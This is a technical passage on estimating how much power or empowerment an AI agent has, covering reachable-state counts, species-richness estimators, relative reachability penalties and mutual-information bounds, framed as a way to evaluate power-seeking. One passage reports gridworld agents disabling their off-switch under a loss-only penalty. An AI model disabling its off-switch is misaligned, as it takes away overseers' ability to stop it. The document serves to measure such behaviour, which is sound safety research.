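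If goals are easy to write and check, it is better to test each of many goals once than to test a few repeatedly. Suppose the agent always achieves half of all possible goals and never achieves the other half. With 500 runs, testing 100 goals five times each gives a standard error of 0.05, while testing 500 goals once each gives 0.022. Repeated attempts still help determine whether the agent fails because a goal is impossible or because the agent is unreliable.

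In the closest published attempt, Song and colleagues had agents pursue random target squares in the grid world and random target arrangements in the Tower of Hanoi. They used the average reward only to check effective empowerment, not to estimate POWER. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown that success on sampled written goals recovers average optimal value.

The Tower of Hanoi shows the gap between what is possible and what an agent achieves. With four disks there are 81 arrangements, and a perfect player can get from any of them to any other in at most 15 moves. Given at least 15 moves, the best policy therefore always succeeds, whatever the starting arrangement. If a language model agent succeeds less often from some arrangements than from others, the difference comes from the agent's planning, because the best policy does equally well from all of them.

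The list of goals affects the estimate as much as the agent does. If 2 goals out of 100 require administrator rights, those rights can add at most 0.02 to the success rate, compared with 0.40 if 40 goals require them. Administrator rights will therefore look almost worthless on a benchmark written to test ordinary shopping, but may look essential on a list written by a security researcher. Near-duplicates also affect the estimate, because fifty versions of "find the cheapest laptop" in a list of 100 give one goal half of the total weight.

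Language models can easily write long lists of goals, but they tend to suggest what a page already offers. If a model reads each page before writing its goals, the goals for R will be about pressing "continue" and those for L about following its three links. A competent agent will achieve nearly all of them, so both pages will score close to 1. The evaluator should therefore write one list for all states before looking at individual pages. If the same language model writes the goals and attempts them, gaps in its knowledge will leave the same options out of both the list and the attempts.

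Generating goals from the facts that define a state can reduce the writer's influence. A program picks one or two facts at random, such as who can read a file and whether an order has gone through, and chooses the values they should have at the end. A language model only turns the result into a sentence. Some of these goals will be impossible, and others will already be true. The evaluator should also report the success rate of an agent that does nothing, since a high score may only mean that the goals needed no action.

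Refusals also need separate treatment, because an agent that refuses a request to delete every customer account may still be able to do it. Counting the refusal as a failure is right for estimating what the agent would do for a user who asked, but it underestimates how much power the agent's account gives.

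## Counting reachable states and remaining choices

Counting reachable states is the least demanding way to estimate power. The evaluator only has to try actions and recognise the states they lead to, whereas estimating POWER requires a good policy for every sampled goal.

### Searching and sampling

If the evaluator can save and restore the environment, a *breadth-first search* can count the reachable states exactly. The search tries every action in the starting state, then every action in each new state it finds, and stops after a chosen number of steps. It never explores a state twice, so the number of trials depends on the number of states, not the number of action sequences. The ten-by-ten maze has about 95 trillion sequences of 20 moves, but a search needs at most 500 trials, one for each of the five actions in each of the 100 cells.

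The program can recognise states it has already reached by storing a *hash* of each one, a short number computed from the state's description. With 64-bit hashes, the chance that at least two of a million different states share a hash is about 1 in 37 million. The choice of what to hash matters much more, because hashing raw text makes every new order number a new state. The evaluator should instead hash the chosen state variables, or group similar pages into clusters first. On a website, the program also has to restore the database before each trial, because the back button does not undo a purchase. Where the agent can type, the search covers only the inputs on the evaluator's list. If that list includes the administrator's password, the count includes all the states that can be reached with it, even if the agent doesn't know the password.

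An evaluator who can only restart from the beginning can use *rollouts*, running a random policy many times and counting the distinct states it reaches. Rollouts easily miss states that take several correct choices to reach. Suppose a settings page is four clicks away, and each page on the way has 30 links, only one of which is right. A random run of four clicks has a 1 in 810,000 chance of reaching the settings page, so 10,000 runs have only a 1.2 per cent chance of finding it.

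### Estimating how many states are missing

Ecologists have long used the number of species a survey found only once or twice to estimate how many it missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how Böhme applied these methods to software testing, with program behaviours in place of species.

Suppose 200 random runs on a website end in 60 distinct states. Of these, f₁ = 24 occur once and f₂ = 9 occur twice. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next run ends in a new state is f₁/n = 24/200 = 0.12. The *Chao1* estimate of the number of missing states is

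f₁²/(2f₂) = 24²/(2 × 9) = 32

This gives a total of about 92 states. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the formula, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), to estimate how many useful prompt fragments remain to be found. Here, the variant gives 27.6 missing states.

Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple estimators of this kind tend to be too low when the sample is small and some species are much rarer than others. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times and gives six different meanings, three of which occur once and two twice. The example assumes that 21 other meanings exist, each with probability 0.01. Good–Turing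 estimates the chance of a new meaning at 0.20, close to the true 0.21, but Chao1 estimates that only 2.25 meanings are missing, instead of 21. If a sixteenth answer had repeated one of the three meanings seen once, the Chao1 estimate would have fallen to 0.67.

Other methods are also inaccurate with small samples. On a genome dataset in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026), eight methods had average errors ranging from 24 to over 3,000 per cent when given 5 per cent of the data, and from 3.5 to 47 per cent when given 40 per cent.

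The estimates also apply only to the evaluator's sampling method. If none of the 200 runs reached the administrator panel, the chance that the next random run will do so is probably at most about 0.12, but an agent instructed to find the panel may go straight there. Spangher and colleagues similarly stress that their estimate covers only what their own sampling process has not yet drawn.

Trivial variants of a page can make the estimate far too high. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) describes the same problem in genetics, where sequencing errors look like new species that occur once. Suppose 20 of the 200 runs end on common pages, each with a unique error code. The number of distinct states rises from 60 to 80 and f₁ from 24 to 44. Chao1 then estimates 108 missing states, which brings the total to 188, up from 92.

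Chiu and Chao detect such errors by estimating the true f₁ from the states seen two, three and four times. For large samples, their estimate is approximately

4f₂²/(3f₃) − f₂f₃/(2f₄)

If f₃ = 4 and f₄ = 3, this gives 21. That is close to the original 24 but far below 44, so the evaluator should look for spurious variants. At state R, every button leads to the same page, but if the page showed a new order number each time, all 200 texts would be unique. The version of Chao1 for f₂ = 0 would then estimate about 20,000 states when there is only 1. A total based on Good–Turing would be undefined, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out for samples with no repeats.

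To count all the states a run passes through, not just the last one, the evaluator can redefine f₁ and f₂ as the numbers of states that occur in exactly one run and exactly two runs. But states in the same run are not independent, since one visit to a rare part of the site can add ten new pages at once. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, a study plan without results, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose checking estimates in automated software testing by changing the size of the sampling unit and seeing whether the estimate stays about the same. An evaluator could do this by grouping the 200 runs into 40 sets of five and recalculating the estimate.

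### Which states an action puts out of reach

A count of options does not change if an agent loses three and gains three others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares the reachability of each state separately. Like attainable utility preservation, the method penalises side effects that the agent's designers did not list.

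The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the mean of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᴺ counts as 0 if it never arrives. The *relative reachability* penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

Penalty(s, b) = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0)

The penalty sums losses in reachability over all states y, and gains do not offset losses. In the undiscounted version, γ is 1 and R is the highest possible probability of ever reaching y, so the penalty covers only irreversible changes. In the discounted version, the penalty also rises when a state takes longer to reach.

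Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four possible states. From the starting state, the agent can reach all four. After breaking the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty relative to the start is 2/4 without discounting and (1 + γ)/4 with discounting. Breaking both vases raises the undiscounted penalty to 3/4.

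The agent can reach two states when only the first vase is broken, and two when only the second is. The counts are equal, but the penalty for being in one state instead of the other is 1/4. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising a loss of empowerment would also miss this kind of swap.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. The obvious baseline is the starting state. Another is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on just its last step. To include delayed effects, this method also compares how the actual and baseline states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

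Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in three gridworlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent should reach its goal without interfering. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In Box, the agent has to push a box aside without trapping the box in a corner. The table shows what agents with the discounted penalty did.

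| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the dish off the belt | Safe | Safe |
| Inaction since the start | Safe | Put the vase back on the belt | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped the person from eating the sushi because eating it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent collected its reward for saving the vase and then let it break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The undiscounted version avoided this because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state failed in Box with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty.

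In a fourth gridworld, agents with the inaction baseline disabled their off-switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. The exception was the simpler penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, which kept agents from disabling the switch with or without discounting. An evaluator looking for power-seeking should therefore report newly reachable states as well as lost ones.

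The exact method compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond gridworlds. They suggest using a set of representative states, and also define a version that gives credit for getting close to a target. On a website, an evaluator could choose 200 target states and test which ones an agent can reach before and after an action. If the action makes 40 of them unreachable, the undiscounted penalty is 0.2. But if the planner used in the test fails to find a route that exists, the evaluator will wrongly count that state as unreachable.

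Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with the crash.

### Measuring another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues train a helper to give another agent, the leader, more choice. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of that future state, which cannot exceed the logarithm of discrete choice. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, which equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads with certainty to a different state.

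Discrete, entropic and immediate choice all depend on the leader's own policy. If the leader gives every action a nonzero probability, discrete choice still counts every state it could reach in n steps. Entropic and immediate choice are lower for a leader with strong preferences, even in a room with many exits.

The horizon affected what the helper learned. In one gridworld, the helper had to stand on a switch to keep a door open for the leader. It did so with long horizons and a high discount factor, but not with short horizons and a low discount factor. In another, the leader's goal was at the end of a narrow corridor. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance because the leader would have had few choices inside. Assistance via Empowerment, a previous method that rewards a helper for increasing the leader's empowerment, was tested with horizons from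 1 to 12 steps and succeeded at both tasks only with a horizon of two.

For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice. In one game, two agents must cooperate to collect apples. With a cooperative partner, the leader had 55 per cent of its maximum immediate choice and earned 94 per cent of the maximum reward. With a random partner, these figures fell to 19 and 4 per cent. A helper trained to increase immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained on choice protected the leader better than those trained on its reward, perhaps because they received feedback at every step rather than only when someone caught the leader.

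They also tested a task without movement, in which the helper distributed resources to two consumers with different preferences. The consumers failed to get what they wanted in 34 per cent of attempts with a random helper, 8 per cent with a helper trained on their rewards, and 7 to 8 per cent with helpers trained on the choice measures.

These results support using choice as a training signal, but the two larger games do not test whether anyone can estimate the number of reachable states at that scale. Immediate choice measures the randomness of the leader's next action, so a leader that picks randomly between two equivalent routes scores higher than one that consistently takes the same route.

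### When the count matches empowerment

If actions are deterministic and the agent can tell the resulting states apart, potential empowerment over n steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach in exactly n steps. The number of states reachable *within* n steps can differ. Suppose a page links to two others, each of which links only back to it. After one step the agent can be in two places (1 bit), but after two steps it can only be back at the start (0 bits). Turner and colleagues use a similar example to show that empowerment may never settle on one value as the horizon grows. Within two or more steps, the agent can always reach three states. If the agent can also stay put on every page, the two counts are the same.

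When outcomes depend on chance, the logarithm of the exact-step count is an upper limit on potential empowerment. The true value can be far lower, as at N, where the agent can end in any of eight states but has no control over which one. Splitting one state into trivial variants raises this limit without giving the agent anything useful.

A count also gives a completed payment the same weight as one of the many ways to sort a shop's reviews. The evaluator has to merge unimportant states or give them less weight if the count is to reflect what people care about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding such weights to relative reachability and learning them from human feedback.

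### Could reach or did visit

The states an agent visited can understate what it could have reached, although evaluators sometimes use the number of visited states, or the entropy of the visits, to measure this. An agent at L that always follows the same link visits one final page and has a visitation entropy of 0 bits, the same as at R, even though it could have reached two other pages from L. A low visit count may simply mean that the agent did its task efficiently.

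Visitation entropy also includes randomness in the outcomes of actions. For one action from a known state, it equals effective empowerment plus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. If the action fully determines the outcome, visitation entropy equals effective empowerment, but it may still differ from potential empowerment. Entropic choice has the same limitation.

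An evaluator can identify more reachable states by joining transcripts from different runs. Krakovna and colleagues did this in their gridworlds by updating the shortest known routes after every observed transition. If one run goes from the shop to the account page and another goes from the account page to the settings, the settings are reachable from the shop even if no run took the whole route. This assumes that transitions are deterministic and that both runs reached the same account page. If only one run was logged in as an administrator, the combined route may not exist.

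### When a count is good enough

A count of reachable states is enough to rank situations by potential empowerment if actions have predictable results and the search is nearly complete. The evaluator can check predictability by repeating some actions from the same saved state. After random sampling, a Good–Turing estimate close to zero is some evidence that the search is nearly complete, especially if a different way of choosing actions finds no new states. Ranking situations by usefulness also requires that the states matter about equally for the goals in question.

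Counts are most reliable for comparing a situation before and after a change that only removes options. Suppose an agent can reliably reach any of 40 final states, and revoking a permission removes 12 of them without adding any or changing how soon the agent can reach the rest. Its POWER cannot have increased, whatever the rewards, because the best of the remaining 28 was already available. If the change instead removes 12 states and adds 15, the count rises, but the agent may not have gained power. The evaluator then has to compare the states available before and after the change and decide which ones matter.

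## Estimating mutual information between actions and outcomes

When outcomes depend on chance, a count of reachable states gives only an upper limit on potential empowerment, so the evaluator has to find the mutual information. If the evaluator knows the transition probabilities, a standard algorithm can calculate it to any precision. On a website, the evaluator has to use a neural network in place of those probabilities, which makes it hard to know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

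### The exact method

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the action probabilities that give the highest mutual information. It starts with all actions equally likely and repeats two steps. For each action a, it first calculates how much the outcomes of that action differ from the outcomes overall:

d(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) log₂ (P(s′ | a) / q(s′))

Here q(s′) is the overall probability of outcome s′ under the current action probabilities. The algorithm then multiplies each action's probability by 2^d(a) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so actions with distinctive outcomes become more likely. The average of d(a), weighted by the action probabilities, is the current mutual information. The algorithm stops when this value hardly changes.

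Suppose a form has two buttons. "Cancel" always returns the agent to the home page. "Submit" works half the time and returns the agent to the home page the other half.

| Round | Chance of "cancel" | Chance of "submit" | d(cancel) | d(submit) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
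| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

The table also bounds the algorithm's remaining error. Ji and colleagues proved that potential empowerment is a radius, so the largest d(a) in any round can't be below the true value. After two rounds, the true value therefore lies between 0.320 and 0.359 bits.

Equal probabilities give close to the maximum mutual information here, but they can give only a small fraction of it. In Jung and colleagues' example with 100 actions, 99 of which are equivalent, d starts at 0.014 for each equivalent action and 6.64 for the remaining one. The first round multiplies the probability of the remaining action by 100 and the probabilities of the others by 1.01. After rescaling, the remaining action has a probability of 1/2, and the mutual information has risen from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

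The gap can also widen with the horizon. In Jung and colleagues' three-state world, the capacity of one state corresponds to 2 effective outcomes at every horizon. With equally likely action sequences, the number falls to 1.75 over two steps and 1.14 over five, because many of the 32 five-step sequences end in the dead end. An evaluator who let an agent act at random for five steps would conclude that the state offered almost no choice.

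The algorithm needs P(s′ | a) for every action. Estimating these probabilities from a few visits can give a positive estimate of mutual information when the true value is zero, as the three trials at state N showed. Nobody can list every text an agent might type, either. The methods below learn from samples instead.

### Predicting the action from its outcome

The first learned method starts from mutual information in the form H(A) − H(A | S′). An evaluator who has the agent's action probabilities π(a) can calculate the first term. The second term depends on the true probability of each action given the outcome, which is unknown, but the evaluator can train a classifier to estimate it. Given the starting page and the next page, the classifier assigns a probability q(a | s′) to each link the agent might have clicked.

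Using q in place of the true probabilities raises the estimate of H(A given S′) by exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. This divergence is never negative, so the estimated mutual information can only fall:

I(A; S′) ≥ mean of [log₂ q(a | s′) − log₂ π(a)]

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. If the agent clicks each of the three working links at L equally often, a perfect classifier gives a bound of 1.58 bits, and one that always assigns the correct link a probability of 0.9 gives log₂(0.9 × 3) = 1.43 bits. At R, where all buttons lead to the same page, the best classifier assigns each button a probability of 1/3, which gives a bound of 0. A classifier that always assigns 0.9 to the first button and 0.05 to each of the others gives −1.35 bits, which is below the true value of 0 and so still a valid lower bound.

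The bound holds only if the evaluator trains the classifier on some transitions and scores it on others. If R's final page shows a unique order number, a network could memorise which button went with each number and score 1.58 bits on its training data, but new order numbers would not help it identify the button.

If the evaluator also has to estimate H(A), the guarantee no longer holds, because that estimate may be too high. Poole, Ozair and colleagues point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that outcomes can still be compared, since H(A) is the same whichever outcome the classifier is given. An evaluator could test, for example, whether the next page or the page ten steps later carries more information about a click.

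Predicting the outcome from the action would also work, but Belikov argues that this is usually much harder, because a transition between two given states has fewer possible causes than a state has possible futures. The difference in difficulty probably shrinks when an action can be a whole paragraph of text.

So far the bound has been applied to effective empowerment, but *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) used it to estimate potential empowerment. The method alternates between improving the classifier and changing the distribution of action sequences so that their outcomes are easier to tell apart. It also limits the entropy of the actions to keep training from diverging, as *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. The estimate can be too low because the classifier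 is weak or because the search missed a better distribution. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) uses the same bound and notes that it is tight when the classifier is well trained and sufficiently flexible.

### Scoring true pairs against random ones

The evaluator can avoid needing the action probabilities by training a *critic*, a network that gives a score T to any pair of an action and an outcome. True pairs come from the transcripts. Random pairs combine an action with the outcome of another visit to the same state. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is

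I(A; S′) ≥ mean of T over true pairs − log₂ (mean of 2^T over random pairs)

Poole and colleagues derive it from the Barber–Agakov bound. They build the classifier from the critic by setting q(a | s′) = π(a) × 2^T / Z(s′), where Z(s′) makes the probabilities sum to 1. π(a) then cancels in the earlier formula, leaving the mean of T minus the mean of log₂ Z. The logarithm of a mean is never below the mean of the logarithms, so replacing the mean of log₂ Z with log₂ of the mean of Z can only lower the bound.

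At L, the best critic assigns a score T of log₂ 3 to every action paired with its own page and a very low score to all other pairs. One third of random pairs match, so the mean of 2^T over random pairs is ⅓ × 3 = 1. The logarithm of that mean is 0, so the bound is log₂ 3 − 0 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is the correct value.

The estimate becomes unreliable when matching pairs are rare. Suppose a page has 1,000 working links and the agent clicks them equally often, so the true mutual information is 9.97 bits. A good critic might assign a 2^T of 1,000 to matching pairs and 0.01 to the rest. With unlimited random pairs, the bound would be 9.95 bits. With 100 random pairs, there is a 90 per cent chance that none match, and the estimate is then 16.6 bits. If exactly one matches, the estimate is 6.6 bits. Further training can make this worse, since lowering the scores of non-matching pairs raises the estimate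 without limit as long as the sample contains no match.

Poole and colleagues therefore warn that estimates from samples are neither upper nor lower bounds. Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of the sampled mean of 2^T is at least (2^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in bits and n is the number of random pairs. For 10 bits and 100 random pairs, the variance is at least 10, while the true mean is 1.

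One remedy replaces the logarithm with a straight line that never lies below it, which gives the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. On average, its estimates equal a true lower bound on the mutual information, but their variance is still high. Song and Ermon instead clip extreme values of 2^T among the random pairs. In their tests, this could cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with NWJ, with similar bias. However, the clipped estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, even on average. On the page with 1,000 links, clipping 2^T to between 0.37 and 2.72 gives a steady estimate of about 11.4 bits, which is too high.

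InfoNCE keeps the guarantee by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic sees one action and K outcomes, of which one is the true outcome and the others come from other visits. If f is the critic's score, the bound is

I(A; S′) ≥ mean over i of log₂ [2^f(aᵢ, s′ᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ 2^f(aᵢ, s′ⱼ))]

Poole and colleagues prove that this holds for any critic. However, the estimate can never exceed log₂ K, because the value of the true pair is also included in the average in the denominator, which limits the fraction to K. With K = 256, the ceiling is 8 bits, and a perfect critic averages 7.76 bits on the page with 1,000 links. A small K can lower the estimate even when the mutual information is below the ceiling. At L, a perfect critic averages 1.38 bits with K = 8 and 1.58 bits with K = 256.

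The error is in a known direction, but it can hide differences. Two pages with 10 and 20 bits would both get estimates just under 8. An evaluator who sees values near log₂ K should raise K, although each doubling adds only 1 bit to the ceiling and quadruples the number of pairs to score. Poole and colleagues note that the critic can learn from small batches, so only the final measurement needs a large K. They also mix InfoNCE with NWJ to raise the ceiling to log₂(K/α), which is 14.6 bits for K = 256 and α = 0.01, but this increases variance. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) presents a newer variant that, with many samples, behaves like a family of bounds running from Donsker–Varadhan, the tightest, to NWJ, the loosest.

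Both kinds of critic need random pairs from the same starting state. Belikov shows that shuffling a whole batch of transitions measures something else:

I(S, A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ given S)

The first term is the information that the starting state carries about the outcome. Suppose a batch covers 256 pages like R, visited equally often, and each leads to its own next page whatever the agent presses. The shuffled quantity is then 8 bits, even though the agent has no control. If the evaluator can't revisit each state often enough, a second critic that is given the starting state and the outcome, but not the action, can estimate the first term. Subtracting its estimate from the shuffled quantity leaves an estimate of the second term.

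### What samples can guarantee

A better network can't remove all of these limits. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit for any method that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. If N is at least 50, the estimate will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96 per cent. This limit is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

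Repeated outcomes are the only evidence of how many outcomes exist. Suppose 200 visits to a page end in 200 different outcomes. Two million equally likely outcomes would produce no repeats 99 per cent of the time, so the data can't distinguish them from infinitely many. The data therefore can't establish that the entropy of the outcome is above about 21 bits. The same limit applies to mutual information, which can't exceed that entropy.

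The limit is stricter for methods that rely on random pairs. An evaluator with N random pairs can't guarantee more than log₂ N bits, even if they know the distribution of true pairs perfectly. The sample can easily miss an event with a probability of 1/N, and that event could bring the true value down to log₂ N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of pairs needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. Measuring 10 bits takes about 1,000 pairs, and measuring 20 takes about a million.

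These limits hardly matter for a page with a few links, but they do for long plans. A sequence of 20 choices among five actions can carry up to 46 bits, and even the looser limit then requires about 800,000 samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE, a well-known estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound, is accurate with far fewer samples.

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee when mutual information is large. The evaluator trains one model to predict the outcome without knowing the action and another to predict it from the action, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. If the losses are 12 and 10 bits, the estimate is 2 bits. Either loss can be too high, so a poor first model inflates the estimate and a poor second model lowers it. If better training would reduce the first loss to 11 bits, 1 of the 2 bits came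 from poor training.

Song and Ermon propose testing whether an estimator has three properties of mutual information. It should give 0 for independent variables, it shouldn't rise when the data is processed further, and it should double for two independent copies of the same problem. On images, no method they tried passed all three tests. The critic-based methods failed the last one because adding a second independent pair hardly changed their estimates when the images shared a lot of information. *MIST* (2025), which trains a network directly on examples with known mutual information, approximately passes the independence test but fails the other two.

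### Letting the agent learn skills

Even a perfect estimate of the mutual information between an agent's actions and the outcome can be misleading if the agent reacts to what it sees. Belikov describes a dealer who draws cards at random and stacks them on a table while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, the stack reveals every wave, so the actions and the final state share 10 bits, even though the robot had no effect on the cards.

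Measuring one action at a time can also miss control that the agent has. In another of Belikov's examples, the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the screen shows whether the two choices differed. If all four pairs of choices are equally likely, neither choice alone has any mutual information with the result, but the two together determine it and so have 1 bit.

Skill-based estimation avoids both problems. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), the agent picks a skill at random at the start and follows that skill's policy until it stops. A classifier then predicts the skill from the first and last observations. The agent earns a reward when the prediction is good, so it learns skills that produce different results. The average reward estimates the logarithm of the number of skills the classifier can tell apart. The robot would score 0, because it picks its skill before the dealer draws any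 cards. In the second example, two skills are enough to control the screen, so the score is 1 bit.

The skills are just one set of policies, while potential empowerment uses the best possible set, so the information the skills carry is a lower bound on potential empowerment. An imperfect classifier lowers the estimate further. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that the number of skills also limits the estimate. At L, two skills can carry at most 1 bit, and three can carry the full 1.58 bits. If all skills are equally likely, four can carry only 1.5 bits because two of them have to share a link, but fifty can carry 1.58.

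*IR-VIC* (2019) is one of several methods that keep the skill probabilities fixed, which simplifies training but means that adding skills doesn't always help. A larger problem is that the agent can only learn skills for places it has found. If it never finds a settings page, the estimate leaves out everything the agent could do there.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains a second policy to move towards states where the skills score highest. To estimate the empowerment of a state, the method averages a learned value over several randomly drawn skills, so it doesn't have to run each skill from every state. The method tries to learn a lower bound, but the learned value can still be too high, and a policy that seeks high values may move towards states with such errors.

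### When every outcome is distinct

Mutual information depends on whether outcomes differ, but not on how much, as Ji and colleagues showed with destinations packed into a tiny region. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a continuous world without randomness, if an agent has K equally likely skills and no two of their paths share a state after the start, the mutual information is γ log₂ K, however close together the paths lie. With 50 skills and γ = 0.99, this is 5.59 bits.

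With continuous actions, mutual information may have no upper limit. Belikov considers an agent whose next state is its action plus random noise. If the actions and noise are normally distributed and the actions have a standard deviation of 1, the mutual information is 3.3 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 6.6 bits for 0.01 and 10.0 bits for 0.001. It approaches infinity as the noise approaches zero. Making the actions ten times larger has the same effect as making the noise ten times smaller.

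The usual solution is to add noise. Jung and colleagues add a little to noiseless simulations and interpret it as limited precision in the agent's movements or sensors. Outcomes that differ by less than the noise then become hard to tell apart. The noise level therefore determines which differences count, much as a state abstraction does for text, so an evaluator should report it with the result.

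### Potential empowerment from recordings alone

All the skill-based methods above need the agent to try out its skills, which may be slow or unsafe. An evaluator may also have only recordings of what other agents did. In October 2026, Garg and colleagues published what they describe as the first method for estimating potential empowerment from such recordings alone. Each recorded transition contains a state, an action and the next state, but not what the agent was trying to do.

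The first component is a model of future states. For every skill z, it learns the chance of finding the agent in state x after a random number of steps:

P(x | s, a, z) = (1 − γ) × [1 if x = s, otherwise 0] + γ × mean of P(x | s′, z)

The agent is still in s with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise its future is the same as if it had started from the next state s′. The formula needs only single transitions, so the model can join pieces of different recordings and predict the future of a skill that no recorded agent followed from start to finish. Garg and colleagues represent each state as a point in a learned space, where the possible futures of each skill form a cloud of fixed width that is easy to sample from.

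The second component is a policy for 50 skills. Training adjusts each skill's actions so that its predicted futures become easier to distinguish from those of the other skills. A penalty keeps the actions close to the recorded ones, because the model has no data on actions that nobody tried. The model and the policy learn together. The estimate for a state is the mutual information between the skill and the future, calculated from futures sampled from the model.

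This estimate would be a lower bound on potential empowerment if it used the true future-state probabilities. With learned probabilities, it can be too high or too low. If the model wrongly predicts that two skills lead to different places, no new experience corrects it.

Garg and colleagues checked the results by eye, because they could not compute exact values in their continuous environments. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, or "ant", the estimates were highest at two corridor junctions and lower in dead ends. In another maze, they dropped sharply at the entrances of teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. When the ant had a ball, the estimates were highest next to the ball and dropped as soon as the ant kicked it away. For a robot arm, they rose as the gripper took hold of a block and fell while it carried the block through the air. Garg and colleagues explain that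 the gripper then has to stay closed, which leaves fewer options. That seems reasonable, but they could also have explained a rise, since an arm holding a block can put it down in many places, so the match with intuition here is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

They also adapted four existing methods to recorded data and compared the resulting maps for the ant in the maze and the ant with the ball.

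| Baseline | What it measures | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF | Information in the recorded actions | A critic compares true pairs with random pairs from the same batch | Reasonable but noisy, with only the broad pattern |
| CF-FlowBC | Information in the recorded actions | InfoNCE, with random actions from a model of the recorded behaviour | Failed |
| DV | Information in the recorded actions | Donsker–Varadhan, with learned models of actions and futures | Almost unbounded |
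| DADS | Information in learned skill labels | Barber–Agakov, with 15 skills | At its ceiling almost everywhere |

The DV result is expected from the example with 1,000 links, since training used only seven random pairs at a time. DADS probably failed for a different reason. It learns to label recorded transitions with skills based on where they started and ended, without using the actions. At N, where the next page is one of eight chosen at random, it could give every page its own label and report 3 bits of control, when the correct value is 0.

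The comparison is less fair to the other three. They measure a form of effective empowerment, which is how much information single recorded actions give about the future. Even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment could look quite different from a map of potential empowerment, especially at γ = 0.99, where one action often gives little information about a state many steps later. CF may therefore have estimated effective empowerment better than the maps suggest. Garg and colleagues adapted CF from EELMA, the estimator that Song and colleagues built for language model agents.

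The new method's estimates depended heavily on the weight of the penalty for leaving recorded behaviour. In one dataset with the ball, most recordings that passed near the ball showed the ant dribbling it. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the estimates were highest around the ball, as expected. With 0.01, they were low exactly at the ball, because every skill had learned to dribble. Similarly, if recorded agents nearly always did the same thing in an administrator panel, the estimates there could be low, and an evaluator might conclude that the panel offered no options. Garg and colleagues found that the weight had to lie within about a factor of ten to give good estimates. It is unclear how an evaluator would choose the weight when nobody knows what the estimates should look like.

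The amount of noise in the actions mattered much less. In the ant maze, varying it by a factor of 1,000 hardly changed the average estimate, although in theory the value should depend on noise. Perhaps the fixed width of the clouds already blurs nearby futures together. If so, which outcomes count as different depends on the model's design rather than on the noise the evaluator chose.

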